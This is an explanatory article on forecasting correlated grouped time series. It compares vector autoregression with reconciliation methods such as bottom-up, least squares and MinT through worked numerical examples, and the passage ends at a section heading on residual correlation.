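# Vector autoregression or forecast reconciliation for correlated grouped series

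## The basics of grouped series, vector autoregression and reconciliation

Grouped time series are collections of series in which some are exact sums of others. For example, the nights tourists spend in each region of a country add up to state totals and then to a national total, and a retailer's sales add up from products to categories and from stores to districts. Forecasters usually need figures at several levels and want them to add up as the data do, so that regional and head offices plan from the same numbers. The series also tend to move together, and forecasters can try to use that to improve their forecasts.

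There are two main ways to forecast correlated grouped series. Forecast reconciliation starts with separate forecasts for every series, then adjusts them so that they add up. Vector autoregression (VAR) is a single linear model that predicts each series from the past values of all of them.

*Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026) traces reconciliation to work by Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade in 1942 on the precision of the components of national accounts. Byron restated that work in 1978 as a constrained optimisation problem, and the forms that forecasters now use date from 2011 and 2019. VARs come from econometrics. In 1969 Clive Granger proposed a test of whether one series helps to forecast another, and in 1980 Christopher Sims argued for VARs as an alternative to large macroeconomic models whose theoretical restrictions he did not believe.

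### Series that add up

Take a country with two regions. Let b₁ be the tourist nights in the north in a given month, b₂ the nights in the south, both in thousands, and a the national total, so that a = b₁ + b₂. The two regional series are the bottom-level series, the most detailed ones in the collection. A summing matrix, S, turns the bottom-level series into the full set:

```
a        1  1
b₁   =   1  0   ×   b₁
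b₂       0  1       b₂
```

S has one row for every series and one column for every bottom-level series. A 1 means that the column's series is included in the row's sum. The series then satisfy y = S b, where y stacks all the series and b only the bottom-level ones. Real summing matrices are much larger. The Australian tourism data that Nguyen and colleagues use have 77 regions, 27 zones, seven states and territories and one national total. That makes 112 series, so S has 112 rows and 77 columns.

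The Australian data form a single nested tree. If the tourism agency also splits nights by purpose of travel, say holiday and business, the small country has four bottom-level series (north-holiday, north-business and so on), which can be summed to the total through either the regions or the purposes. Bertani, Jensen and Satopää (2025), in *Joint Bottom-Up Method for Probabilistic Forecasting of Hierarchical Time Series*, note that some authors reserve "hierarchical" for the nested tree and "grouped" for data with several routes to the total. The algebra is the same, since only the rows of S change, and "grouped" in the broad sense includes both.

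Forecasts are coherent if they obey the same sums as the data: the forecast of a equals the forecast of b₁ plus the forecast of b₂. Base forecasts, the ones that forecasters make for each series before any adjustment, usually fail this test. To see why, suppose that over a long record the north averages 60, the south 40 and the country 100. A forecaster fits a first-order autoregression to each series, which predicts next month's value from this month's value of the same series:

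- b₁ next month = 30 + 0.5 × b₁ this month
- b₂ next month = 8 + 0.8 × b₂ this month
- a next month = 30 + 0.7 × a this month

This month the north is at 70 and the south is at 30, so the total for the country is 100. The forecasts are 65 for the north, 32 for the south and 100 for the country. The regional forecasts sum to 97, which is 3 less than the forecast for the country.

The three equations give inconsistent forecasts, though none of them is wrong. Half of the north's departure from its average remains the next month, compared with four fifths of the south's. The north is now 10 above its average and the south is 10 below. Because the north's surplus shrinks faster than the south's shortfall, the regional forecasts add up to less than 100. The equation for the total uses only the total, which is exactly at its average of 100, so it predicts 100 again.

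Nguyen and colleagues explain the general point in terms of information. Under squared error, the best forecast of a series is its expected value given what the forecaster knows. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the best forecasts always add up when they are based on the same information. Here each forecast uses only the past of its own series, so the forecasts need not add up.

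### Vector autoregression

Each equation in a vector autoregression (VAR) includes past values of every series in the model. The OTexts section *12.3 Vector autoregressions* motivates this with an example from the 2008–2009 financial crisis. The Australian government made cash payments to households in December 2008, retailers reported strong sales, and incomes then rose as a result. Because income and spending affect each other, an equation that allowed influence in only one direction would omit one of these effects.

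A VAR with two series and one lag, a VAR(1), has two equations:

- b₁(t) = c₁ + φ₁₁ b₁(t−1) + φ₁₂ b₂(t−1) + e₁(t)
- b₂(t) = c₂ + φ₂₁ b₁(t−1) + φ₂₂ b₂(t−1) + e₂(t)

In these equations, t counts months, the c's are constants, and φ₁₂ is the effect of last month's southern value on this month's northern value. The terms e₁ and e₂ are shocks, the part of each month's figure that past values do not predict. They average zero and are uncorrelated from one month to the next, but e₁ and e₂ may be correlated within a month.

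Suppose the two regions follow this system:

- b₁(t) = 28 + 0.4 b₁(t−1) + 0.2 b₂(t−1) + e₁(t)
- b₂(t) = 8 + 0.8 b₂(t−1) + e₂(t)

Suppose the shocks have variances of 72 and 36 and a covariance of 18. Then the three single-series equations above are the best first-order autoregressions for data from this system, so both sets of numbers describe the same country.

For a one-step forecast, the forecaster puts in this month's values and sets the future shocks to zero. The north's forecast is 28 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62, and the south's is 8 + 0.8 × 30 = 32. A two-step forecast needs next month's values, which are still unknown, so the forecaster uses the one-step forecasts instead. This gives 28 + 0.4 × 62 + 0.2 × 32 = 59.2 for the north and 8 + 0.8 × 32 = 33.6 for the south. Repeating the substitution gives forecasts for later months, which eventually approach the averages of 60 and 40.

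With k series and p lags, the general VAR(p) is

y(t) = c + Φ₁ y(t−1) + Φ₂ y(t−2) + … + Φₚ y(t−p) + e(t),

where y(t) stacks the k series that the model includes and each Φ is a k × k table of coefficients. The entry in row i and column j of Φ₂ is the effect of series j two periods ago on series i now. The number of coefficients therefore grows with the square of the number of series, which becomes the main practical obstacle in large collections. Ordinary least squares, one equation at a time, is the usual way to estimate them. This assumes that the series are stationary, meaning roughly that they fluctuate around fixed averages with stable variances and correlations over time. If they wander instead, OTexts recommends a VAR on the period-to-period changes, or an error-correction version of the model if the series wander but some linear combination of them is stationary.

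The example contains two kinds of dependence between the regions, and the rest of the subject depends on distinguishing them. Lagged dependence is a link between one series' past and another's present, represented here by the coefficient of 0.2. It would arise if some visitors toured the south one month and the north the next. Contemporaneous dependence is correlation between the shocks to the two series in the same period, represented here by a covariance of 18, or a correlation of about 0.35. It would arise if an unannounced airline strike emptied hotels in both regions at once.

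The VAR forecasts above use only lagged dependence. This month's southern figure is known in time to forecast next month's northern figure, but a shared shock affects both regions in the same month, so one region's figure gives no advance warning of it in the other. Contemporaneous dependence still affects the uncertainty of the total. The one-step error of the summed VAR forecast has a variance of 72 + 36 + 2 × 18 = 144, whereas treating the regional shocks as independent would give 108. Bertani and colleagues criticize methods that model each bottom-level series independently because they can understate the risk in the totals when the series are positively correlated.

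The plain correlation between two series does not separate the two kinds. In this system, b₁ and b₂ have a correlation of 0.5, which comes partly from the shared shocks and partly from the effect of the south's past values on the north's current value. A forecaster could not tell from the correlation alone whether a VAR would help.

The south Granger-causes the north if the south's past improves forecasts of the north beyond what the north's own past gives. In a two-series VAR, this means that at least one coefficient on the lags of b₂ in the equation for b₁ is nonzero. Here the south Granger-causes the north (coefficient 0.2), but the north does not Granger-cause the south (coefficient 0). Despite its name, Granger causality concerns only prediction. A third influence that reached the south first and the north a month later could produce the same coefficients, and a campaign to fill southern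 hotels would then do nothing for northern ones.

### Reconciliation

Linear reconciliation methods all have the form

ỹ = S G ŷ,

where ŷ stacks the base forecasts of all the series and ỹ the reconciled ones. The matrix G turns the full set of base forecasts into new forecasts for the bottom-level series, and S then adds those up. The result is coherent whatever G contains, because the last operation is the sum itself. The methods differ only in G. Most of the theory restricts it to matrices for which G S is the identity matrix, so that forecasts which already add up pass through unchanged. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, explain, a G of this kind adds no bias of its own: if the base forecasts are right on average, the reconciled ones are too.

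The simplest choice is bottom-up, which Li and colleagues date to Dunn and co-authors in 1976. Its G discards the forecast of the total and keeps the other two:

```
G  =   0  1  0
       0  0  1
```

The forecasts become 65, 32 and 97. The OTexts textbook section *11.2 Single level approaches* notes that *bottom-up* forecasting loses no information through aggregation, but that bottom-level data can be noisy and hard to model. Totals are often smoother, with clearer trends and seasonal patterns, but *bottom-up* does not use a forecast of the total, even when a good one exists.

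Least-squares reconciliation uses every base forecast. Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, introduced it for hierarchies, with

G = (S′S)⁻¹ S′,

where the prime marks a transpose. The formula finds the coherent forecasts closest to the base forecasts in ordinary Euclidean distance. For the small hierarchy the calculation fits on a few lines:

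```
S′S  =  2  1        (S′S)⁻¹  =  1/3 ×   2  −1
        1  2                           −1   2

S G  =  1/3 ×   2   1   1
                1   2  −1
                1  −1   2
```

The first row makes the new total two thirds of its own base forecast plus one third of the sum of the regional forecasts: 2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × 97 = 99. The second row makes the new north forecast two thirds of its own base forecast plus one third of the forecast implied by the other two series, the total minus the south: 2/3 × 65 + 1/3 × (100 − 32) = 66. The same calculation for the south gives 2/3 × 32 + 1/3 × (100 − 65) = 33. The new forecasts add up, since 66 + 33 = 99. The method splits the gap of 3 equally, lowering the total by 1 and raising each region by 1.

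Those weights of two thirds and one third depend only on the structure of the hierarchy. They would be the same even if forecasts of the total had been excellent for years and forecasts of the north had been poor. Least squares therefore suits a forecaster who has no record of past errors, but a forecaster with such a record can do better.

MinT, short for minimum trace, uses that record. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, set

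G = (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹ S′W⁻¹,

where W is the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors. Among all G that add no bias, this one minimises the sum of the error variances of the reconciled forecasts. That sum is the trace of their error covariance matrix, hence the name. If W is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to least squares. In practice forecasters estimate W from past errors, often with shrinkage of the covariances towards zero, or they keep only the variances.

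For the two regions the exact W for one-step forecasts follows from the system above:

| | a | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 153 | 94.5 | 54 |
| b₁ | 94.5 | 75 | 18 |
| b₂ | 54 | 18 | 36 |

The version that uses only variances divides the gap among the forecasts in proportion to their variances, so the least reliable forecast changes most. The total's share is 153/264 of the gap, so it falls to 98.3, while the north rises to 65.9 and the south to 32.4.

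With the full matrix, the adjustment changes direction. The total falls to 95.5 and the north to 63.5, while the south stays at 32. The north falls even though the regional forecasts summed to less than the total forecast. A form of MinT given by Nguyen and colleagues explains why. MinT in effect regresses the past errors of each bottom-level forecast on the past gaps between the total forecast and the regional sum, then corrects the new forecast by the fitted amount. In this system, the northern forecast tends to be too high by 0.5 for each unit by which the total forecast exceeds the regional sum. The gap is 3, so the north loses 1.5. The south's errors are unrelated to the gap, so its forecast does not change.

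Li and colleagues describe the same calculation as forecast combination, the old practice of averaging several forecasts of one quantity. The north has a direct forecast of 65 and an indirect forecast of 68, which is the total forecast minus the south forecast. Least squares weights them 2/3 and 1/3. MinT weights them 1.5 and −0.5, which still sum to one, and gives 1.5 × 65 − 0.5 × 68 = 63.5. In a larger collection, each bottom-level series has its direct forecast plus one independent indirect forecast for every aggregated series. Li and colleagues prove that MinT is equivalent to choosing the best weights separately for each bottom-level series.

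### Summing a VAR, and measuring accuracy

The VAR forecasts for next month were 62 and 32. Their sum, 94, serves as the forecast of the total, so no reconciliation is needed. Any bottom-up forecast adds up by construction, but here a separate forecast of the total from the same model and information would also be 94. This is because, given both regions' pasts, the expected value of the total, a, is the sum of the expected values of b₁ and b₂.

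Bertani and colleagues extend this from single figures to probability distributions. They prove that the joint distribution of the bottom-level series is enough to produce the best possible probability forecast for every series in the collection. Any other subset from which the rest can be calculated would also work, such as the total and the north, with the south found by subtraction. Least squares has no unique solution for a VAR with all three series, because the total is the sum of the regions. The proof concerns the true joint distribution, so forecasts from a VAR with badly estimated coefficients can be very inaccurate even though they add up exactly.

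The one-step forecasts for the small country now stand as follows:

| Method | North (b₁) | South (b₂) | Total (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts, one series each | 65 | 32 | 100 |
| Bottom-up | 65 | 32 | 97 |
| Least squares | 66 | 33 | 99 |
| MinT, variances only | 65.9 | 32.4 | 98.3 |
| MinT, full covariance matrix | 63.5 | 32 | 95.5 |
| VAR on the regions, summed | 62 | 32 | 94 |

MinT with the full covariance matrix comes closest to the VAR, but it corrects the base forecasts using only the amounts by which they fail to add up, so it may miss information in the regions' separate histories.

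One month's outcome could favour any row of this table. The usual yardstick is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE: take many forecasts made h steps ahead at different dates, square the difference between each forecast and the value that followed, and average. In symbols,

MSFE(h) = (1/N) × Σ [ y(t+h) − ŷ(t+h | t) ]²,

where N is the number of forecasts and ŷ(t+h | t) is the forecast made at time t for h periods later. Over a long run, the one-step MSFEs of the three base forecasts are the diagonal entries of W: 153 for the total, 75 for the north and 36 for the south. For unbiased forecasts the trace that MinT minimises is thus the sum of the MSFEs over all series.

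That sum depends on the scale of the series. The national total accounts for 153 of the 264 here, and its share can be even larger in a collection with hundreds of small series under one large total. A method can therefore improve the overall figure while making the forecasts for most individual series worse. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues report the percentage change in MSFE relative to the base forecasts separately for the country, states, zones and regions, and as an average over all series.

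## What each method gains from correlation when the process is known

In the two-region country, the one-step MSFEs of the base forecasts sum to 264 over a long run. MinT with the exact error covariance matrix lowers the sum to 256.5, and the VAR lowers it to 252. These figures assume that the forecaster knows every coefficient and covariance, which makes it possible to calculate the most each method could gain from a given kind of correlation. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients and covariances, and estimation error can reverse the ranking.

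### Forecasts based on the same information

The best forecasts under squared error add up if they rest on the same information, and the proof takes one line. Let Ω stand for that information, which could be the past of every series or only the past of the total. Because S is a fixed matrix, it can move outside the expectation:

E[ y(t) | Ω ] = E[ S b(t) | Ω ] = S E[ b(t) | Ω ].

This is the full proof that Nguyen and colleagues give for their first proposition. It holds for any Ω and any model, including models with trends or non-normal shocks, as long as Ω is the same for every series.

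The proposition concerns expected values. Bertani and colleagues have a corresponding result for whole probability distributions, which is that the joint distribution of the bottom-level series is enough for the best forecast. The result holds when forecasts are judged by any strictly proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true distribution.

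The reason is again that the upper-level series are fixed sums. If a forecaster simulates pairs of northern and southern figures from their true joint distribution and adds up each pair, the sums follow the true distribution of the total. The total's history adds no information, because the forecaster can compute it from the two regional histories.

The distribution has to be joint because separate distributions for the two regions do not determine the distribution of their sum. As Bertani and colleagues note, quantiles do not add up, although means do. If b₁ and b₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, each has a 10% chance of exceeding 1.28, but their sum has a 10% chance of exceeding 1.81, not 2.56.

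### When the regions help to forecast the total

A planner who needs only the national total could forecast it from its own past and ignore the regions. Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights*, compares this with a forecast of the total from a joint model. With a known process, the joint forecast is never worse at any horizon h:

MSFE of the total from all the histories ≤ MSFE of the total from its own history.

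A forecaster with all the histories could still forecast from the total's past alone. The expected value given all the histories has the lowest MSFE of any forecast they could make, so it is at least as accurate as the forecast from the total's past. The difference between the two MSFEs is the average squared difference between the two forecasts, so the forecasts are equally accurate only if they are identical.

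Lütkepohl gives the condition for this as

w′Φ(L) = ψ(L)w′.

The vector w holds the weights in the sum, which are all 1 for a plain total. Φ(L) gives the effects of each series' past shocks on the current value of every series, and ψ(L) gives the effects of the total's own past shocks on its current value. In words, an unexpected extra thousand nights must have the same effect on later totals regardless of the region where they occur.

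In a VAR(1), this means every column of the coefficient table has the same sum. The two-region country does not meet this condition, because an extra thousand nights in the north this month add 0.4 thousand to next month's national total, while an extra thousand in the south add 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 thousand. The planner therefore needs to know how many nights were spent in each region, which the total's history does not show.

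Even when the bottom-level series are independent, Lütkepohl's condition holds only if they all have identical dynamics. Suppose one series is pure noise with variance 1, and another is a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.8 and an independent shock of variance 1. Forecasting each from its own past and adding the results gives an MSFE of 2 for the total. The best forecast from the total's own past has an MSFE of about 2.37, because the total's history does not separate the lasting movements from the noise.

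The same condition can be stated in terms of Granger causality. In a model that contains the total and enough of the bottom-level series to recover the rest, such as the total and the north, the total's own past is sufficient if and only if the other series do not Granger-cause the total. Lütkepohl expects this condition to hold rarely, since the components are part of the total.

The advantage also fades as the horizon grows if the total is stationary, because both forecasts approach its mean and both MSFEs approach its variance. The joint forecast can stay better even at long horizons if the total does not revert to a mean.

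The inequality does not cover a third option, which is to forecast each region from its own past and add the results. This forecast and the direct forecast of the total each use information the other lacks, so either can be more accurate. In *What do we know about comparing aggregate and disaggregate forecasts?*, Sbrana and Silvestrini (2009) compare the two and argue that Lütkepohl's condition for identical forecasts is sufficient but not necessary for equal MSFEs. Forecasts that use different information can differ every month and still be equally accurate on average.

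### A region that leads another

A simple lead-lag process shows the most that MinT and a VAR can extract from lagged dependence. Suppose many visitors tour the north in one month and the south in the next. With the averages subtracted, let

- b₁(t) = e(t)
- b₂(t) = 0.8 e(t−1) + u(t),

where e has variance 1, u has variance 0.36, and the two shocks are independent of each other and from month to month.

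The best base forecast for the north is zero, because the series is pure noise with variance 1 and its own past doesn't help predict it. On its own, the south also looks like pure noise. This month's figure contains e(t−1) and u(t), and last month's contains e(t−2) and u(t−1), so the two have no terms in common. The best forecast from the south's own past is therefore also zero, with an MSFE of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The same-month correlation between the two regions is zero as well.

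The total is a(t) = e(t) + 0.8 e(t−1) + u(t). Its variance is 1 + 0.64 + 0.36 = 2. Its covariance with last month's total is 0.8, because e(t−1) appears in both, and its covariance with earlier totals is zero. A series with this pattern is a first-order moving average,

a(t) = v(t) + θ v(t−1),

where v(t) is the part of the total that its own past does not predict. Matching the variance and the covariance gives two equations:

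- (1 + θ²) × var v = 2
- θ × var v = 0.8

The solution with θ below 1 is θ = 0.5 and var v = 1.6. The forecaster can recover v(t−1) from past totals, so the base forecast of the total is 0.5 v(t−1), with an MSFE of 1.6. The MSFEs of the three series sum to 1 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.60.

The VAR equation for the south includes last month's northern figure, which equals e(t−1). The southern forecast is therefore 0.8 b₁(t−1), and its error is u(t), with variance 0.36. The north's error variance stays at 1. The total's error is e(t) + u(t), with variance 1.36. The three error variances sum to 1 + 0.36 + 1.36 = 2.72.

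*Ideal MinT.* Both regional forecasts are zero, so the gap between the forecast of the total and the regional sum is the forecast of the total itself. Call it g = 0.5 v(t−1). Its variance is 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. MinT regresses the error of each regional forecast on this gap:

1. The north's error is e(t), which is unrelated to anything in the past, so its coefficient is 0.
2. Since a(t) = g + v(t), the total has a covariance of 0.4 with g. None of this comes from the north, so all of it comes from the south. The south's coefficient is 0.4/0.4 = 1.
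3. MinT therefore adds the whole gap to the southern forecast, whose MSFE falls to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
4. The new forecast of the total is 0 + g, the same as before, with an MSFE of 1.6.

The sum is 1 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 3.20. The same method gives the figures for bottom-up and least squares:

| Method | North (b₁) | South (b₂) | Total (a) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up from single-series forecasts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.00 |
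| Base forecasts | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.60 |
| Least squares | 1.04 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 3.47 |
| Ideal MinT | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.20 |
| VAR on the regions, summed | 1 | 0.36 | 1.36 | 2.72 |

Least squares lowers the sum but makes the forecasts of the north and the total slightly worse, whereas MinT worsens none of the forecasts. *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (Wickramasuriya, 2021) proves that, with the exact W, the MSFE of MinT for each series is no higher than that of least squares or the base forecasts. MSFE is an average, so MinT can still increase the total squared error in a particular month. Least squares cannot, because it moves the forecasts to the nearest point in the set of coherent forecasts, and the outcome always lies in that set.

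MinT stops at 3.20 because the base forecasts are 0, 0 and g, and any weighted combination of them is a multiple of g. The predictable part of the south is 0.8 e(t−1), with variance 0.64, and g accounts for only 0.4 of this because the total's history mixes e with u. No choice of weights could do better. The missing information is last month's northern figure, which the northern base forecast leaves out because it does not help to predict the north.

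MinT can thus pass information from one forecast to another, but it cannot recover information that no base forecast contains. A small change to the example removes its gain altogether. Add a western region that loses the visitors the south gains:

b₃(t) = −0.8 e(t−1) + w(t),

where w is another independent shock with variance 0.36. The two effects of e(t−1) now cancel in the total, which becomes e(t) + u(t) + w(t), pure noise with variance 1.72. All four series look like noise on their own. All four base forecasts are zero, they add up, and there is nothing to reconcile. The MSFEs sum to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.72 = 4.72, with or without MinT. A VAR predicts both followers from the north and lowers the sum to 1 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 1.72 = 3.44. In this case the forecast of the total is no better than before, and the entire gain is at the regional level.

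The VAR's advantage in these examples lasts for one month. Two months ahead, the south depends on a northern shock that has not yet happened, so every method forecasts zero.

### Two regions that share a hidden factor

MinT comes much closer to the best possible forecast when the regions move together because of a common influence. Nguyen and colleagues construct such a case. In the notation used here, their process is

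- f(t) = 0.6 f(t−1) + ε₁(t)
- b₁(t) = 1 + 0.8 f(t) + ε₂(t)
- b₂(t) = 1 + 0.8 f(t) + ε₃(t),

with a = b₁ + b₂ and independent normal shocks of variance 1. The factor f could be consumer confidence, say. The forecaster never observes it and has only the histories of the three series.

Because the process is known, the authors can derive the best forecast of each series from its own past without estimation error. The error variances are 4.99 for the total and 1.8 for each region. In 10,000 simulated one-step forecasts, the MSFEs of these base forecasts sum to 8.600. Least squares reduces the sum to 8.583, and ideal MinT reduces it to 8.569. The authors' own method, information combination, regresses each series on all the base forecasts and reduces the sum to 8.484.

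How close these come to the best possible figure depends on how precisely f can be estimated from the three histories together. The Kalman filter gives this precision, because it updates both the estimate of an unobserved variable and the variance of that estimate each time new data arrive.

The difference between the regions is ε₂ − ε₃, which does not contain f. It is also uncorrelated with ε₂ + ε₃, the noise in the total, because the two shocks have equal variances. Knowing how the nights split between the regions therefore does not improve an estimate of f made from the total's history.

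Apart from a constant, the total equals 1.6 f(t) plus noise of variance 2. Let P be the variance of the error in predicting f one month ahead, once the filter has settled down. Observing the total reduces this variance from P to P/(1 + 1.28P). Moving forward a month multiplies it by 0.6² = 0.36 and adds 1 for the new shock. In the long run the result must equal P again:

P = 0.36 P/(1 + 1.28P) + 1, which simplifies to 1.28P² − 0.64P − 1 = 0.

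The positive solution is P = 1.1686. The total has an MSFE of 2.56P + 2 = 4.9915, and each region has an MSFE of 0.64P + 1 = 1.7479. The lowest possible sum of the three MSFEs is 4.9915 + 2 × 1.7479, or about 8.487.

Nguyen and colleagues remark that even information combination does not achieve what forecasts based on all the histories could. That is true in general, and in the lead-lag example no combination of the base forecasts gets below 3.20. But it is not true of their own example, where the base forecast of the total uses all the relevant information and half of that forecast is the best forecast of either region. A regression on all the base forecasts can find those weights, so the exact value for information combination is also 8.487. The simulated 8.484 is slightly below this theoretical minimum by chance. With 10,000 forecasts, the standard error of each simulated sum is about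 0.1.

| Method | Simulated sum | Exact sum |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 8.600 | 8.592 |
| Least squares | 8.583 | 8.575 |
| Ideal MinT | 8.569 | 8.567 |
| Information combination | 8.484 | 8.487 |
| Best forecast from all the histories | – | 8.487 |

All the differences are small, since even the best method improves on the base forecasts by only about 1.2%. The regions are strongly related, but each region's own history already contains much of the available information about f.

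MinT falls short here for a different reason than in the lead-lag example. By symmetry, it adds to each region half the gap between the base forecast of the total and the sum of the regional base forecasts. The new northern forecast is therefore half the forecast of the total, which is the best forecast, plus half the difference between the two regional base forecasts. That difference is noise, because the regions always have the same expected value and their base forecasts differ only through past values of ε₂ and ε₃. The noise adds 0.04 to the MSFE of each region, which accounts for the whole difference between 8.567 and 8.487.

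A second version of the experiment gives one forecaster information from outside the data. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a finance ministry that knows the schedule of its own future payments. They let the forecast of b₂ use next month's actual value of f and leave the other two forecasts unchanged. The base MSFEs then sum to 7.776. Least squares reduces this only slightly, to 7.508, but MinT reduces it to 4.343 and information combination to 3.952, compared with a theoretical minimum of 4. Even a perfectly specified VAR on the three histories could not get below 8.487. Reconciliation can therefore beat a perfect VAR if some of the base forecasts contain information that the VAR lacks.

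### Shocks that arrive together

Suppose instead that each region depends only on its own past, but the two regions' contemporaneous shocks are correlated. The expected value of b₁ given both histories is then the same as its expected value given its own region's history. The VAR's cross-region coefficients are all zero, so its point forecasts equal the single-series forecasts, however correlated the shocks are.

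Ideal MinT cannot improve the regional forecasts either. Their errors consist only of shocks unrelated to the past, while the gap between the forecasts depends only on the past, so regressing the errors on the gap gives coefficients of zero. MinT therefore leaves the regional forecasts unchanged and replaces the forecast of the total with their sum, which is the bottom-up forecast. This holds for any correlation between the shocks, even though that correlation appears in W, so a large off-diagonal entry in W is not evidence that MinT will improve the regional forecasts.

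As in the two-region country, what changes is the uncertainty of the total. If each regional error has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the variance of the total's error is

1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.

A forecaster who treated the regions as independent would get a variance of 2, and the prediction interval would be about 18% too narrow (its width would be √(2/3) of the correct width). For a normal distribution, an interval meant to contain 95% of outcomes would contain about 89%. A hotel chain deciding how much spare capacity to hold would underestimate the risk of a month in which both regions fill up. If the correlation were −0.5, the variance would be 1 and the same forecaster would overestimate the risk.

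A joint model can be worthwhile for this reason alone, but it does not need lagged cross-region terms. The forecaster could keep the single-series equations and estimate the covariance matrix of their errors.

### What MinT assumes about the base forecasts

The original theory of MinT assumes unbiased base forecasts, and there is some dispute about what this requires. In the weak sense, a forecast is unbiased if its errors average zero over a long run. In the strong sense, its errors must average zero given everything known at the time, including the past of every other series. Ando and Narita (2022), in *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation*, state the assumption in the strong sense, as do Nguyen and colleagues.

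Single-series forecasts usually satisfy only the weak version. In the lead-lag example, the southern forecast of zero is right on average. But in the month after a northern figure of 2, it is too low by 1.6 on average, an error that anyone with the northern data could have predicted. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such forecasts meet the condition under which MinT is optimal only when no series in the collection Granger-causes another, which they consider very unlikely in real data.

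Under the strong condition, MinT has little to correct. Base forecasts computed from the histories alone satisfy the condition only if they equal the expected values given those histories, and the coherence proof shows that such forecasts already add up. A gap can remain only if the forecasts include something from outside the data, such as a manager's arbitrary adjustment. So if MinT needed the strong condition, it would have no justification in most of its actual uses.

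But the formula for the weights does not need it. Ando and Narita split the error of a reconciled forecast into two parts:

y − ỹ = (I − S G) S b + S G (y − ŷ).

This algebra holds for any base forecasts. If S G S = S, the first part is zero, so the reconciled error is S G times the base error, and its mean squares are the diagonal of S G W G′S′. MinT is the G that minimises the sum of that diagonal subject to S G S = S. The derivation uses W and this restriction, and requires no assumption about which histories the base forecasts draw on. The result still holds if the base forecasts are biased even in the weak sense, as long as W contains the average squares and products of the errors without first subtracting their means.

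Ando and Narita also show that the best G does not depend on how much the forecaster cares about each series. In their example, GDP gets a larger weight in the sum of the MSFEs because its forecast attracts more attention than forecasts of its components. This does not change G, because the G that is best for one series does not make the forecast of any other series worse. With the exact W, a large national total can therefore dominate the sum without affecting G.

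What unbiasedness does is to justify the restriction S G S = S, which keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased. The 2019 paper that introduced MinT describes the restriction as necessary for this as well as sufficient. Nguyen and colleagues show that it is not always necessary, using the hidden-factor process. There, a forecaster could discard the regional forecasts and give each region half the forecast of the total:

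```
G  =   0.5  0  0
       0.5  0  0
```

This G breaks the restriction, but its results are unbiased whenever the forecast of the total is, because the two regions always have the same expected value. The two positions are compatible because Ando and Narita require unbiasedness for every possible set of regional expected values, which makes the restriction necessary, while Nguyen and colleagues require it only for the expected values that a particular process can produce. Those values may follow a pattern that lets a different G give unbiased results.

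The restriction can therefore reduce accuracy, because it forces MinT to leave any coherent set of forecasts unchanged. If the base forecasts in the hidden-factor example were 3 for the total, 1.7 for the north and 1.3 for the south, MinT would keep them, although 1.5 for each region would be better. Wickramasuriya proves that, for every series, the best G without the restriction has an MSFE no higher than MinT's. That unrestricted G is the same as information combination in its basic form. It can also pull noisy forecasts towards their long-run averages, which the restriction rules out, so it can be more accurate than MinT even if the base forecasts are unbiased in the strong sense.

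The claim that MinT needs base forecasts built on every series' history is therefore wrong about the best weighting that satisfies S G S = S, and right about the best forecast overall. The two examples separate the possible reasons for a shortfall:

| Sum of one-step MSFEs | Lead-lag example | Hidden-factor example |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights with S G S = S (ideal MinT) | 3.20 | 8.567 |
| Best weights without the restriction | 3.20 | 8.487 |
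| Best forecast from all the histories | 2.72 | 8.487 |

In the hidden-factor example, the restriction causes the whole shortfall, and a different way of combining the same base forecasts would remove it. In the lead-lag example, the shortfall comes entirely from the base forecasts, and the only way to remove it is to let the southern forecast use the north's past.

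## Checking whether the past of one series helps predict another

A VAR can improve point forecasts only if some of the series depend on past values of others, so it makes sense to check for this before building one. Correlation between the raw series is not evidence of such dependence, because shared shocks, a common trend or a common season can produce a high correlation even when one region's past doesn't help forecast the other.

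### Correlation from trend and season

Suppose the same seasonal swing makes up 80% of the variance of tourist nights in each of two regions, and the remaining 20% is unrelated. The correlation between the regions is then 0.8. But a single-series model with a seasonal term already captures the swing, so adding the other region's past values would not improve the forecast.

Series that wander cause more trouble, because subtracting a trend line does not remove the wandering. In 1969 Coen, Gomme and Kendall reported that British car production six quarters earlier and commodity prices seven quarters earlier predicted the Financial Times share index. The t-statistics were 14.1 and −9.9, and values beyond about ±2 are significant at the 5% level. *Some Comments on a Paper of Coen, Gomme and Kendall* (Box and Newbold, 1971) refitted the equation, allowing its errors to be correlated from one quarter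 to the next. The errors behaved like a random walk, a series whose changes are unpredictable, and the t-statistics shrank to about 1.8 and −1.0. Over 16 one-quarter forecasts, the original equation had an MSFE of 969, against 386 for a forecast of no change.

Box and Newbold also generated five independent random walks of 50 values, subtracted a trend line from each, and chose the lag with the largest correlation for each pair. All ten correlations tested as significant. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, regressed one independent random walk on another 100 times and found a "significant" relationship 76 times. When they used the changes instead of the levels, the count fell to 8.

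The reason is that autocorrelated series contain less independent information than their length suggests. For two unrelated first-order autoregressions with coefficients φ and φ*, Granger and Newbold give the variance of the sample correlation over T periods as

var(r) = (1/T) × (1 + φφ*)/(1 − φφ*).

If both coefficients are 0.9, the variance is 9.5 times the usual 1/T, so the limits for significance should be about three times as wide. If either coefficient is zero, the usual limits are correct, so removing the autocorrelation from just one of the two series is enough to make them valid.

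### Correlating the residuals

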